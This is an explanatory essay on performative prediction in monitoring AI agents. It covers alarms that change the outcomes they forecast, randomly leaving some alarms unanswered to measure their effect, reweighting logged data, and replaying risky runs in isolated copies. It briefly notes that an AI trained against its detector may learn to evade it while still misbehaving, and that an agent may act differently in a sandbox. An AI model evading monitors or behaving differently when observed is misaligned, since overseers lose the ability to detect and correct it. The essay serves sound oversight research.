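A team that withdraws an alarm system because its AUROC has fallen could be removing one that works. Training an AI system against the detector that monitors it can weaken the detector, because the AI system may learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave.

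Performative predictions are forecasts that influence what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a shift in the data distribution caused by deploying a predictive model. The problem is older than machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing how people behaved. Other scholars replied that a forecaster could, in principle, find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes.

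For example, suppose a type of task fails 50% of the time without help, and operators give more help when the forecast is worse, so that the failure rate is 50% − 0.4 × forecast. A forecast of about 36% is accurate, because it leads to a failure rate of about 36%. A false forecast of 100% would lead to a failure rate of only 10%, as long as operators believed it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always possible in such situations, but shows that they are often undesirable.

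### Leaving some alarms unanswered

Operators can keep their records useful by not responding to a small random share of alarms. Suppose 1,000 runs a month set off an alarm, 60% of them would fail without a response, and responding prevents half of those failures. If the operators leave a random 100 of these alarms unanswered, about 60% of those runs will fail, compared with about 30% of the other 900. After one month, the operators can estimate that responding lowers the failure rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

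The unanswered alarms also provide the data to retrain the forecaster. Each had a 10% chance of going unanswered, so each gets a weight of 10, and together the 100 represent all 1,000 alarms. To calculate such weights later, developers need to log the forecast, the action and the probability of that action.

Leaving some alarms unanswered allows about 30 failures a month that a response would have prevented. If a failure costs $100 and a response costs $10, the failures cost $3,000 and the skipped responses save $1,000, for a net cost of $2,000 a month. Leaving only 1% of alarms unanswered would cut this to $200 a month, but it would take ten months to collect as many unanswered alarms.

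Operators may also learn from the alarms and become more careful with other runs. Comparing individual alarms would then miss part of the benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing medical forecasters in a cluster-randomised trial, in which some caregivers get the forecasts and others don't. An AI company could do the same with teams of operators. Comparing failures before and after the company introduces the forecaster is less reliable, for the same reasons as with any other version change.

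When an alarm is too serious to ignore, such as a warning that an agent is about to delete a customer's data, the operator could stop the real run and let a copy continue in an isolated environment, where the deletion would do no damage. The copy's behavior would show whether the alarm was right, provided that the isolated environment behaves like the real one and the agent does not act differently there.
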